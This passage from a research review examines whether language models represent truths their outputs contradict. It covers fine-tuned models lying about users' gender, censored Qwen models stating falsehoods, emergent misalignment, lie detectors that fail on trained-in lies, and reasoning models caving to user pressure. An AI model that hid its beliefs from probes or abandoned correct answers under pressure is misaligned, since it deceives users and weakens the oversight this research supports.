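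Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may contribute to the problem as well as preference optimisation. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B with SFT and then with either RLHF or DPO, using a public dataset of general human preferences. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly because of SFT, which trained the models to imitate the responses that people had preferred.

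The same models became much more likely to agree with stereotypes about demographic groups, with agreement rising from below 0.4 to above 0.8. Li and colleagues suspect sycophancy. A general drift towards "yes" could also explain the rise, because the models also improved on an ethics test in which the right answer was always yes. But it can't explain the TruthfulQA result, since the models had to choose among four or five options on that test. All four models are small and old by current standards, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to recent chat models.

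### Facts that tuned models stop producing

A chat model may also give a wrong answer because it cannot retrieve the right one. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 100 questions about the area of places such as lakes. They phrased each question in several ways, sampled 8 to 12 answers, and accepted any figure within 5% of the true area.

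The table's first three columns show how often a model's most frequent answer was correct. The last two show the ceiling, which is the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, base model's prompt | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
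| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The column with the base model's prompt controls for the chat format. Given the same unfinished sentences as the base model, such as "The total area of Vygozero is", the tuned Gemma-3-27B scored 0.58, almost the same as in chat format, so the drop must come from changes to its weights. The size of the drop also varies a lot between models. With only 100 questions, the differences of 0.08 for Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Nemo could be chance, but those for the two Gemma-3 models are far too large for that.

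Khalil and Mourad infer from the lower ceiling that the tuned Gemma-3 forgot facts it had learned. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they looked only at outputs. Gekhman and colleagues showed that a right answer can be missing from many samples and still be recoverable from the hidden states. Fitting a probe to both versions of Gemma-3, with the same candidate areas, would help show whether tuning erased these facts or only made them harder to produce.

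The loss is greatest for exact numbers. In a contest covering six kinds of fact, Khalil and Mourad's full system scored 0.684 with the base Gemma-3-27B and 0.568 with the tuned version in chat format. The difference was 0.203 for areas but only 0.012 for a country's neighbours. A chat model's error on an obscure number is therefore weak evidence that it is asserting something it represents as false.

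### Role-play

A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth, but it may not still represent this as false, because a prompt can change a model's beliefs as well as its output. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, whereas in more theatrical scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. They suggest that the plain instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was being honest when it called itself Qwen.

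Smith and colleagues examined only Gemini's outputs, but *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* adds evidence from hidden states. In that study, researchers had two chat models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, play 15 historical characters. For each character, they wrote false statements that the person would have endorsed and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have endorsed the false claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

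A probe trained to distinguish falsehoods the speaker would have endorsed from those the speaker would have rejected was 95.2% accurate, so the hidden states contain a clear signal for endorsement. That signal is almost exactly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), but an unweighted cosine can mislead, so the truth probe's scores are better evidence that the two are separate. On average, the truth probe scored true statements that people of the time accepted at +0.41, endorsed falsehoods at −1.10 and rejected falsehoods at −0.97. A probe that followed historical opinion would have scored endorsed falsehoods well above rejected ones.

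This rules out one version of the worry about assertability, but not the one that matters most for chat models. Today's users and raters would reject both kinds of falsehood, so a probe that tracked what people accept now would produce the same pattern of scores.

Prompting alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but the truth signal moved much less. On the probe's raw scale, the prompt lowered the scores of falsehoods the character endorses by 0.86 less than those of falsehoods the character rejects, and this difference was in the same direction for all 15 characters. The model therefore treats the character's false beliefs somewhat differently from other falsehoods, though the paper finds that they did not cross into the region of true statements.

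The effects depend on the kind of training, and the table compares three kinds in Llama. SFT trains the model on 300 answers in character. Character training uses DPO and the model's own descriptions of itself to instil a whole outlook. In emergent misalignment, narrow harmful training makes a model malicious in general. The shift is measured on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The behavioural columns show how often the model stood by a falsehood after the challenge "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and how often it reasoned from the falsehood when answering a related question.

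| Training | Shift in truth score | Stands by falsehood | Reasons from falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 to 0.20 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After SFT, the model still has an internal truth signal and is only weakly committed to the false claims it makes in character. It plays Darwin fluently but usually retracts his errors when questioned, often while staying in character. It stood by 64.9% of the true statements it made as Darwin, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge.

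The description "represented as false" fits assertions produced by character training and emergent misalignment less well, because the model's representation of the statements has also shifted toward true. The two shifts are not exactly comparable, because they were measured on different statements. The paper measures the shift from character training relative to falsehoods that the person would have rejected, and its size depends on the layer. The statements for the misaligned models include praise for dictators, where the label "false" mixes facts with values. But flat denials of historical atrocities, which are factual claims, were also among the statements whose scores rose most.

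Both kinds of training also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.40 for character training and 0.58 for emergent misalignment, so the researchers refitted the probes. For emergent misalignment, the original probe showed at least as large a shift as the refitted probe did, so refitting did not create the result.

How firmly a model defends a claim is only loosely related to the claim's probe score, so it is an unreliable measure of how true the model represents the claim as being. Across statements by the SFT characters, the rate of standing by a falsehood rose from roughly 7% at one standard deviation below the mean probe score to 27% at one standard deviation above it. Character training also made Llama stand by falsehoods slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, even though it shifted Llama's truth scores less.

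### Censorship

Researchers induce role-play and emergent misalignment in experiments, but Chinese developers train the models they release to censor political topics. These models often state falsehoods instead of refusing to answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tests two of them, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers selected the questions on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, so the results don't show how often it misleads people in general. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reference answers, which contain more than 1,500 facts in all, and another uncensored model checked them.

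The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they store the facts. Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Training the 8B model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics raised the share of facts it revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%. The examples contained none of these facts, so the model must already have stored them.

Both models could also recognise their own falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model one of its earlier answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored models told truthful answers from untruthful ones nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking them to confess worked less well. When asked directly whether its last response contained inaccurate statements, the 8B model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

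This is good evidence that a model's judgement of truth can differ from what its training made it say. It is weaker evidence that the judgement tracks truth rather than what people outside China accept, because the reference facts come from American models and Qwen3's verdicts might follow the majority view in its pretraining text. On well-documented events, the majority view will usually match the truth.

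The study's probes were trained on 306 pairs of conversations in which the assistant makes the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one conversation the user has asked for accurate information, and in the other for false information. On the censored answers, these probes did about as well as self-classification for the 8B model and worse for the 32B model.

Casademunt and colleagues take this transfer as further evidence that the models represent the truth value of censored statements. But two conversations that contain the same statement don't differ in that statement's truth, so the probe must have learned whether the context calls for honesty or falsehood. Its success suggests that hidden states during censored answers resemble those during instructed lies. The researchers also chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by how well the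 probes did on ten other censored questions, so the choice of probe was not fully independent of the topic.

Both Qwen3 models mentioned more correct facts when the chat markers that separate user from assistant were removed and the models continued a plain document instead. So did three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528. The obvious interpretation is that censorship training changed what the models write in the assistant's turn but not how they predict other text.

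That may be part of the explanation, but the document did more than remove the markers. It introduced a censored Chinese AI, gave the evasive reply such a system might produce, and then asked for the reply of an "Unbiased AI". A good text predictor would write whatever a critic of censorship would write, whether or not it was true. Other results suggest that the format isn't decisive. Filling the context with 16 earlier questions and truthful answers made the models more honest in the ordinary chat format, and even filling it with unrelated chat helped. No method removed all the falsehoods.

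DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B stated falsehoods on these topics much less often than the original R1, so the researchers left it out of the study. They suggest that this may be because it was built on Llama, which is uncensored. If so, a student model can learn a teacher's reasoning style without learning all of its false assertions.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Researchers first test most lie detectors on models instructed or pressured to lie in a prompt. Cooney ran this test on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. He used trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so the model probably knew the answer when it lied.

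The first detector was a probe on the hidden states over the model's reply. The second was a probe on the hidden states at a single later token, where the model answered the follow-up question "did you lie?" The third was a classifier that used only the model's output probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after the reply. The fourth was a separate language model that judged the full transcript, including any chain of thought. All four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

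Cooney then studied the 13 fine-tuned reasoning models, which lie about their own behaviour. Some, for example, assume that the user is a woman and write accordingly, but deny having any idea of the user's gender. The table compares the median results on these models with those on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

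| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the follow-up answer | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy overstates the collapse. Cooney set each threshold so that the detector would flag only 1% of ordinary answers. At that threshold, the probe on the reply was barely better than chance on the fine-tuned models, but its AUROC was still 0.75. Much of its failure therefore comes from a misplaced threshold, though the fall in AUROC shows that the signal also became weaker.

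Cooney trained new detectors on each fine-tuned model, so outdated probes can't explain the loss. The subject of the lies had also changed, from trivia to the model's own habits. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the subject, he used a system prompt to make the original models produce the same denials about gender. The probe on the reply and the detector based on unrelated questions also did badly on these prompted denials, so both seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained in. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted denials but did worse on the fine-tuned models, which is the best evidence that training a lie into a model can hide it from a probe.

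The judge that read the chain of thought kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose written reasoning revealed their beliefs even when their answers contradicted them.

It is unclear how far the results extend to lies that arise in ordinary training. All 13 models come from two closely related versions of Qwen, and Cooney notes that lies from other stages of training could look different inside the model. None of the models had learned to evade a detector, which would presumably make their lies harder to detect.

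### Belief or reflex

These comparisons assume that the fine-tuned models were lying, which is hard to establish. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still represents the sky as blue. But it may have come to represent the sky as green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as true or false. In either case, a lie detector should not flag the sentence, but a benchmark that labels every such sentence a lie will count that correct result as a failure.

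Smith and colleagues compare the reflex to an opossum playing dead. The opossum's behaviour misleads predators, but we can explain it without assuming that the opossum plans to mislead them. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent will conclude. Standard fine-tuning shapes what a model does but doesn't determine whether the model is more like the opossum or the poker player. For example, a model that learns to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may represent its answer as false, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

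Their objection applies even to the modest aim of detecting statements a model knows are false, whether or not it intends to deceive. A researcher still has to establish what the model believes when it makes the statement. The evidence usually comes from a different prompt, such as a neutral version of the same question, but Gemini's adoption of the Qwen identity shows that a belief might not carry over from one prompt to another.

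The three possibilities predict different behaviour. If training has changed the belief, the model should also use the new version when it reasons about related matters, as the misaligned Llama did 82% of the time. If the answer is a reflex, it should appear mainly on questions close to the trained one and affect little else. If the model is lying, it should still act on the true version wherever it has no reason to hide it.

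Cooney used such a test to check what the models with a secret about gender believed. For example, he asked them to translate into French a message about a trip to the bakery, where the verb and adjective endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.5 27B used the gender they had learned in 60% of these new cases on average, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%. A perfect score was unlikely because a translator can often avoid the choice. The best earlier model of this kind scored 49%. Another earlier model, which was supposed to believe that the user was female, translated as if the user were male 23% of the time. Cooney also surveyed seven families of earlier fine-tuned models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that would make their statements lies. This makes it hard to interpret the successes and failures that earlier studies reported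 for lie detectors on such models.

The translation test avoids a problem that Smith and colleagues see in ordinary conversation, where a model's only actions are further statements. If a chat model says opposite things in two conversations, nothing marks either statement as the sincere one. Observers can't look to its actions for the answer, as they usually can with a person who says one thing and does another. The censored Qwen3 models have this problem in a mild form, because their false answers, truthful continuations and verdicts on their own answers are all text. Smith and colleagues think that models acting as agents may be easier to study, since an agent can do something that contradicts what it says.

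Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Even with careful verification, researchers can therefore only build tests from models whose beliefs show up somewhere, which biases the tests. Cooney's models wrote their beliefs in the chain of thought. A detector could do well on these models by responding to deception they had just put into words, but miss a model that never writes its belief down.

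## Reasoning models: the internal answer, the written reasoning and the final answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, which gives researchers something else to compare with the hidden states and the final answer. A probe may find an answer that the written reasoning has not reached yet. The model may also reach the right answer in its reasoning and then give a different one, as Cooney's fine-tuned models did when they wrote a belief in the chain of thought and denied it to the user. Or the hidden states, the reasoning and the final answer may all be wrong, which leaves no correct answer to recover from the hidden states. Comparing a probe's result with only the final answer cannot distinguish these cases.

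Most probes in the earlier sections predict whether a statement or answer is correct, but several probes used on reasoning models predict which answer the model will eventually give, right or wrong.

### An answer readable before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam benchmark, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers used three methods to estimate the model's final answer at many points in each chain of thought.

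One was an attention probe. An ordinary linear probe reads a single hidden state, while an attention probe reads all the hidden states so far at one layer and learns which of them to weight most. In its simplest form, it computes

z = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

and classifies z as A, B, C or D. Here hᵢ is the hidden state at token i, and q is a vector that the probe learns. Boppana and colleagues trained it on chains of thought cut off at random points, using the model's own final answer as the label.

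In another method, forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted the opening of a final answer, and compared the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. The remaining method used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor, which read the reasoning so far and named the answer that R1 or GPT-OSS seemed to be heading for. The researchers told the monitor not to solve the question itself and let it reply that the text showed no preference yet.

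On held-out MMLU questions, the attention probe for R1 had an accuracy of 88.0%, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A linear probe on single tokens had an accuracy of 31.9%, barely above guessing, and an attention probe trained on random labels had 28.2%. Information about the answer therefore seems to be located at particular tokens, so probing only one token of a long trace can easily miss it.

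On MMLU, the probe and forced answering could often identify the final answer from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. But on GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast accuracy rose for the probe and for the monitor. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker in that model.

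The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its hidden states already point confidently to an answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from the company where most of the researchers work, adds that the word does not imply deception, and that a confident model may still have good reason to keep checking. The monitor was told to give no answer when in doubt, which exaggerates the early gap, because a trace that goes through the options neutrally does not show which one the model favors. The probe was trained only on MMLU, but the contrast between the benchmarks does not depend on it. Forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same contrast for R1 (0.505 against 0.010).

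In one of the study's worked traces, the question is what the command `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. The command works in Python 2, but Python 3 requires parentheses.

| Point in R1's reasoning | Probe's reading |
|---|---|
| Start | Leans towards B, which follows Python 2 syntax |
| After going through each option | About 90% confident in B |
| Step 38, where R1 notes how Python 3 differs | Shifts sharply from B to C |

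In another trace, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

The Python trace shows that a confident probe reading midway through the reasoning may still reverse later. Such reversals are not very common on MMLU. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

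Written doubts also correlate somewhat with the hidden states. In traces where the probe stayed above 90%, R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden insight about half as often as in other traces (0.020 against 0.045 times per step). But the researchers did not find that shifts in the probe's reading consistently came before or after changes of mind in the text.

Distilled versions of R1 settled later than R1 did. The best probe's average accuracy on MMLU was 55% for the 1.5B version and 73% for the 32B version, compared with 88% for R1. All the distilled models are much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so the difference could be due to distillation, size or both.

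### A settled answer or the next word

A chain of thought that compares several candidate answers has to name them. Just before the model writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it, so a probe for "the answer" might detect the upcoming name instead of a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) introduces a test to distinguish the two.

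Suppose the right answer is "red", and the model is about to write that "blue" is also possible. Han and colleagues took the hidden state just before "blue" and fitted two probes of the same kind to many such states. One predicts the next candidate the model will name, and the other predicts its final answer. They used only traces with a correct final answer, and only positions before the trace had first named that answer. With K candidates, guessing gets the final answer right 1/K of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one, so a probe that merely learns to avoid the right answer would score 1/(K − 1). The emission gap subtracts both baselines:

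Δ = [accuracy on next mention − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K]

where the baselines are averages over questions. On synthetic logic puzzles, the probes for Qwen3.5-4B identified the next mention 96.6% of the time (baseline 23.4%) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (baseline 18.6%), a gap of about 0.70. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.575. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

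An insensitive probe could also explain the low figure for the final answer. To check this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to Qwen's hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%, so the probe would have detected a signal of that kind and size. A real signal might be weaker or take another form.

These puzzles resemble GPQA-Diamond more than MMLU, because the models have to work out the answer. Llama did no better than chance when it had to answer directly, but reached 51.1% after writing out its reasoning. The models may not have had a final answer at the positions Han and colleagues tested. Their probes also read one token at a time, the method that failed in *Reasoning Theater*.

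Han and colleagues therefore ran another test much closer to the original study, using Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, MMLU questions and an attention probe over all the earlier tokens. This time the order reversed. The probe for the final answer beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter by 62.8 points, while the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 23.0. Even before the trace had mentioned any option letter, the probe for the final answer beat the baseline by 40.2 points. The two margins are hard to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace and the next mention keeps changing, but the probe was clearly not just reading the next word.

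The finding of an early answer on easy multiple-choice questions therefore holds up against the objection. But an answer that can be read early may still change, so the finding does not show that the model has decided. The two tests differ in model, task, probe and positions, so it is unclear why they disagree. An attempt to run the same probe on both tasks failed because the probe for the next mention did not train properly on the puzzles.

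Intervening on an early signal is a better test of whether it shapes the outcome. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning tokens. Pushing the hidden states along the direction for this decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its chain of thought. At least some early decisions therefore influence the reasoning that follows, though the study tested decisions about actions, not judgements about what is true.

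### The model's answer or the right one

On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe picked the model's own answer at 79.8% of positions and the correct one at 11.5%. This is expected, because Han and colleagues trained the probe to predict the model's answers. For the same reason, the early answers in *Reasoning Theater* show only that a model may be heading for an answer, true or false, before its text makes this clear. They are not evidence that the model represents the truth while saying something else.

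Finding hidden knowledge requires a probe trained on correctness. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes such probes for nine models, including some trained by reinforcement learning. A linear probe separated right from wrong chains of thought with an AUROC of 0.95, 0.20 higher than detection from the text alone. The probe already reached 0.79 at the first reasoning step, but there it may mostly be detecting how hard the question is, since the model has hardly begun to make mistakes. Replacing hidden states in wrong chains of thought with those from right ones made the output incoherent, so the study provides no evidence that the signal controls the answer.

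*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) comes closer to recovering an answer from the model's hidden states. The researchers took hidden states from single tokens in a chain of thought and inserted them into a separate run in which the model answered the question directly. The model then often answered correctly, even when the original chain of thought had ended in a wrong answer. This is stronger evidence than a probe's success because the model itself turned the hidden state into an answer. However, the models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length.

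### Free continuations and forced answers

Forced answering also has a weakness, because it interrupts the model in a way that normal use does not. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) measured the effect of this interruption on 500 competition mathematics problems. They cut each chain of thought after its first tenth and tried two ways of getting an answer. In the first, they let the model continue freely eight times and counted the problem as recoverable if at least six continuations reached the right answer. In the second, they appended a phrase that demanded the final answer immediately.

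For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, 70% of the problems were recoverable, but only 34% of the forced answers were right. On 208 of the 500 problems, the model reached the right answer when it continued freely but not when it was forced to answer. One of these problems was to find the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight free continuations gave the right answer, while the forced answer was 50. Another was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))) for f(x) = 2ˣ, which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value of f(f(1)).

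The model can still work out the answer during a free continuation, so Wang and Zhu's evidence doesn't support their description of a model that knows the answer before it can say it. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of these problems in an ordinary attempt, so most continuations would probably have succeeded even if the first tenth of the reasoning had contained no trace of the answer. The forced answer of 4 looks like the result of a half-finished calculation.

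They also prove that the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the free and forced distributions:

P_free(a*) − P_forced(a*) ≤ max over A of |P_free(A) − P_forced(A)|

where a* is the right answer and A is any set of possible outputs. This must hold, because the right answer is one of the sets on the other side. The bound shows that the demand for an answer changes the model's behaviour, but it would hold equally well if the model had not yet computed the answer.

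Wang and Zhu read no hidden states, so the detection-extraction gap is not a gap between hidden states and output in this report's sense. But it matters for interpreting forced answers. A correct forced answer shows that the model can already produce that answer, while an incorrect one may result from the interruption. The MMLU results in *Reasoning Theater* are fairly safe from this problem because forced answers there were good from the start.

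Dalton proposes a stricter standard for commitment. In his addition experiments, he counts a model as committed only once the answer it gives when asked is right and stays right at every later point. By this measure, models usually commit near the end of the chain of thought, even though probes can read the carried digits throughout. He therefore recommends testing whether an early answer persists before treating it as a commitment.

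### Right reasoning, wrong answer

In the studies so far, the model has an internal answer before its written reasoning reaches one. The final answer can also be wrong when the written reasoning is right. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested for this under pressure from a user. After a model's first answer, they challenged it eight times by expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong answer, but never gave new evidence. The judge was Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the models tested. It read each chain of thought and identified the answer the reasoning reached, without seeing the question or the correct answer.

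In one example, Qwen3-32B answered a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. The correct option was C, a location between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but then told the user it was D, "at all three sites".

Li and colleagues examined the first time each initially correct answer became wrong. The table gives their results for Qwen3-32B on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

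| Questions and mode | Answers that turned wrong | Share of these with reasoning still right |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, thinking on | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge, thinking off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking on | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking off | 37.1% | 14.6% |

They conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch. But the last column gives mismatches as a share of failures, and there were fewer failures with thinking. On the general knowledge questions, multiplying the two columns gives a mismatch on about 6% of answers with thinking and 4% without. Cases where the reasoning did not contain the right answer either fell much more, from about 26% without thinking to 6% with it. Thinking therefore mainly protected the model from being talked out of the right answer altogether.

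Results from other models are consistent with the idea that the mismatch occurs only when the reasoning is in a separate segment. The share was 52.9% for GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU-Pro and 22.2% for Gemma-4-31B, which wrote its reasoning in the same text as its answer. These figures are based on only 17 and 9 changed answers, respectively. Qwen's share was 32% on grade-school arithmetic, where the answer is the last line of the calculation.

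Because Qwen3-32B had judged its own reasoning, Li and colleagues checked the labels by giving GPT-4o the reasoning from 100 mismatched cases. GPT-4o's answer matched Qwen3-32B's label in 86 cases and differed in one, and it found no clear conclusion in the other 13. However, both judges received reasoning cut to 6,000 characters. If the cut removed the end of a long trace, both would have missed any change of answer there.

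A further measurement makes that explanation unlikely for most cases. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities Qwen3-32B gave to the possible answer letters at the point after the reasoning where it would write its answer. The right letter was the most likely in 84% of the mismatched cases, with an average probability of 0.82, and in 96% of the cases where both the reasoning and the answer were right.

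This measurement is based on outputs, not hidden states, so it does not show that the model has hidden knowledge. The letter may be likely only because the model has just written "The answer is C" in its reasoning. The measurement also doesn't fully explain the wrong answers. Li and colleagues think that something overrides the right letter, probably attention to the user's suggestion. But the model draws its next token from these same probabilities, so nothing can override the letter after they are computed. Either random sampling sometimes picked a less likely letter, or the model gave its answer in a different context from the one tested. The result was similar (86%) when the test used the model's own wording before the letter, so sampling is the more plausible explanation for at least some cases.

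Having the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning also failed, lowering accuracy on the general knowledge questions by 2.6 points. The reasoning contained both the right option and the user's wrong one, and the rewritten answer often adopted the wrong one. At least some of these chains of thought were therefore less conclusive than the label "right reasoning" suggests.

### Flawed arguments that fool the model

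Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found the opposite case, in which a model gives a wrong verdict and probes find no correct one in its internal states. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the final answer. Some solutions had their steps shuffled or an essential step removed. Others used circular reasoning or relied on a premise missing from the problem. A model that solves the problem itself and compares only the final answers will miss all of these flaws.

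Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, all of which solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. The models were much worse at recognising the damaged solutions as flawed, a shortfall the researchers call a production-evaluation gap. GPT-5 recognised 51.6% of them, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, recognised 83.4%. People solved 80.8% of the problems in an easier subset and caught 74.5% of the flaws.

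Some of the missed flaws are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there are 20 trucks, but it also mentions that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks on the grounds that this amounts to a valid equation, which is lenient but not absurd. People were also close to chance at noticing missing steps.

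Sun and colleagues looked for a hidden correct verdict by training linear probes on four open models. The probes read the hidden state at the end of each solution, before the model began its evaluation. The researchers first trained a probe to separate sound solutions that the model accepted from flawed ones that it rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

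The result is less surprising than it looks, because the probe could have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether a solution was sound. The two always matched in the training examples. A probe that predicted the verdict would be wrong about every flawed solution the model accepted. A second probe provides better evidence. Its training data included flawed solutions the model had accepted, correctly labelled as flawed, and it still did no better than about chance on new ones. This suggests that the model represented these solutions much like sound ones, at least in ways a linear probe can detect.

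Both probes read a single token. *Reasoning Theater* found that an attention probe could recover answers that a linear probe missed almost entirely, so an attention probe might still find a trace of the flaw. Until someone tries this, the probes' failure is evidence against an easily readable correct verdict, but it doesn't prove that the model contains no correct verdict.

Sun and colleagues also fitted probes at ten points during the model's evaluation. For the solutions that fooled GPT-oss-20B, the estimated probability that the model represented the solution as valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The model became internally more committed to the wrong judgement as it wrote its reasoning, so the reasoning was not covering up a correct one.

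The models judged the reasoning partly by whether its final answer was right. To test this, Sun and colleagues copied the solutions, raised each final answer by one, saved the hidden states at the altered answer, and inserted them into runs on the original solutions. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts across the four models. They suspect that training which rewards only final answers encourages this, but they did not compare models trained in different ways.

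Basic RLVR would give full reward to a solution with a right answer and a broken argument. In these models, the signal that probes read tracks that kind of acceptability more closely than it tracks the soundness of the argument. When probes are used to study truth and assertability, a "correct" reading therefore may not mean that the argument is sound.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

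Many recent models can answer with or without a chain of thought. Comparing the two modes keeps the weights the same, which avoids the probe drift that occurs when reinforcement learning with code rewards changes a model. The comparison shows the effect of writing out the reasoning, but not the effect of training a model to reason, because both modes share that training.

On simple factual questions, reasoning can help a model produce answers that it otherwise would not. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, all three were more likely to give the right answer at least once, and on one benchmark Qwen3-32B's chance of doing so nearly doubled. The gain was no larger on questions that required several steps, so it probably came from better recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost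 Keys?* (2026) likewise reports that frontier models can recall 10% to 20% of facts only by reasoning.

Part of the benefit doesn't depend on what the model writes. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, because the extra tokens gave the model more computation before it answered. The content of the reasoning also helped. A short list of related facts from the original reasoning, with statements of the answer removed, restored most of the benefit even with reasoning off. If the model had invented facts in its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

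Gekhman and colleagues connect these gains to hidden knowledge, the subject of their earlier paper *Inside-Out*. On this view, reasoning narrows the gap between what the model has stored and what it outputs. This fits their results, but they did not measure hidden states, so nobody has yet shown that the recovered answers are the ones a probe would have found.

Reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes on trivia questions.

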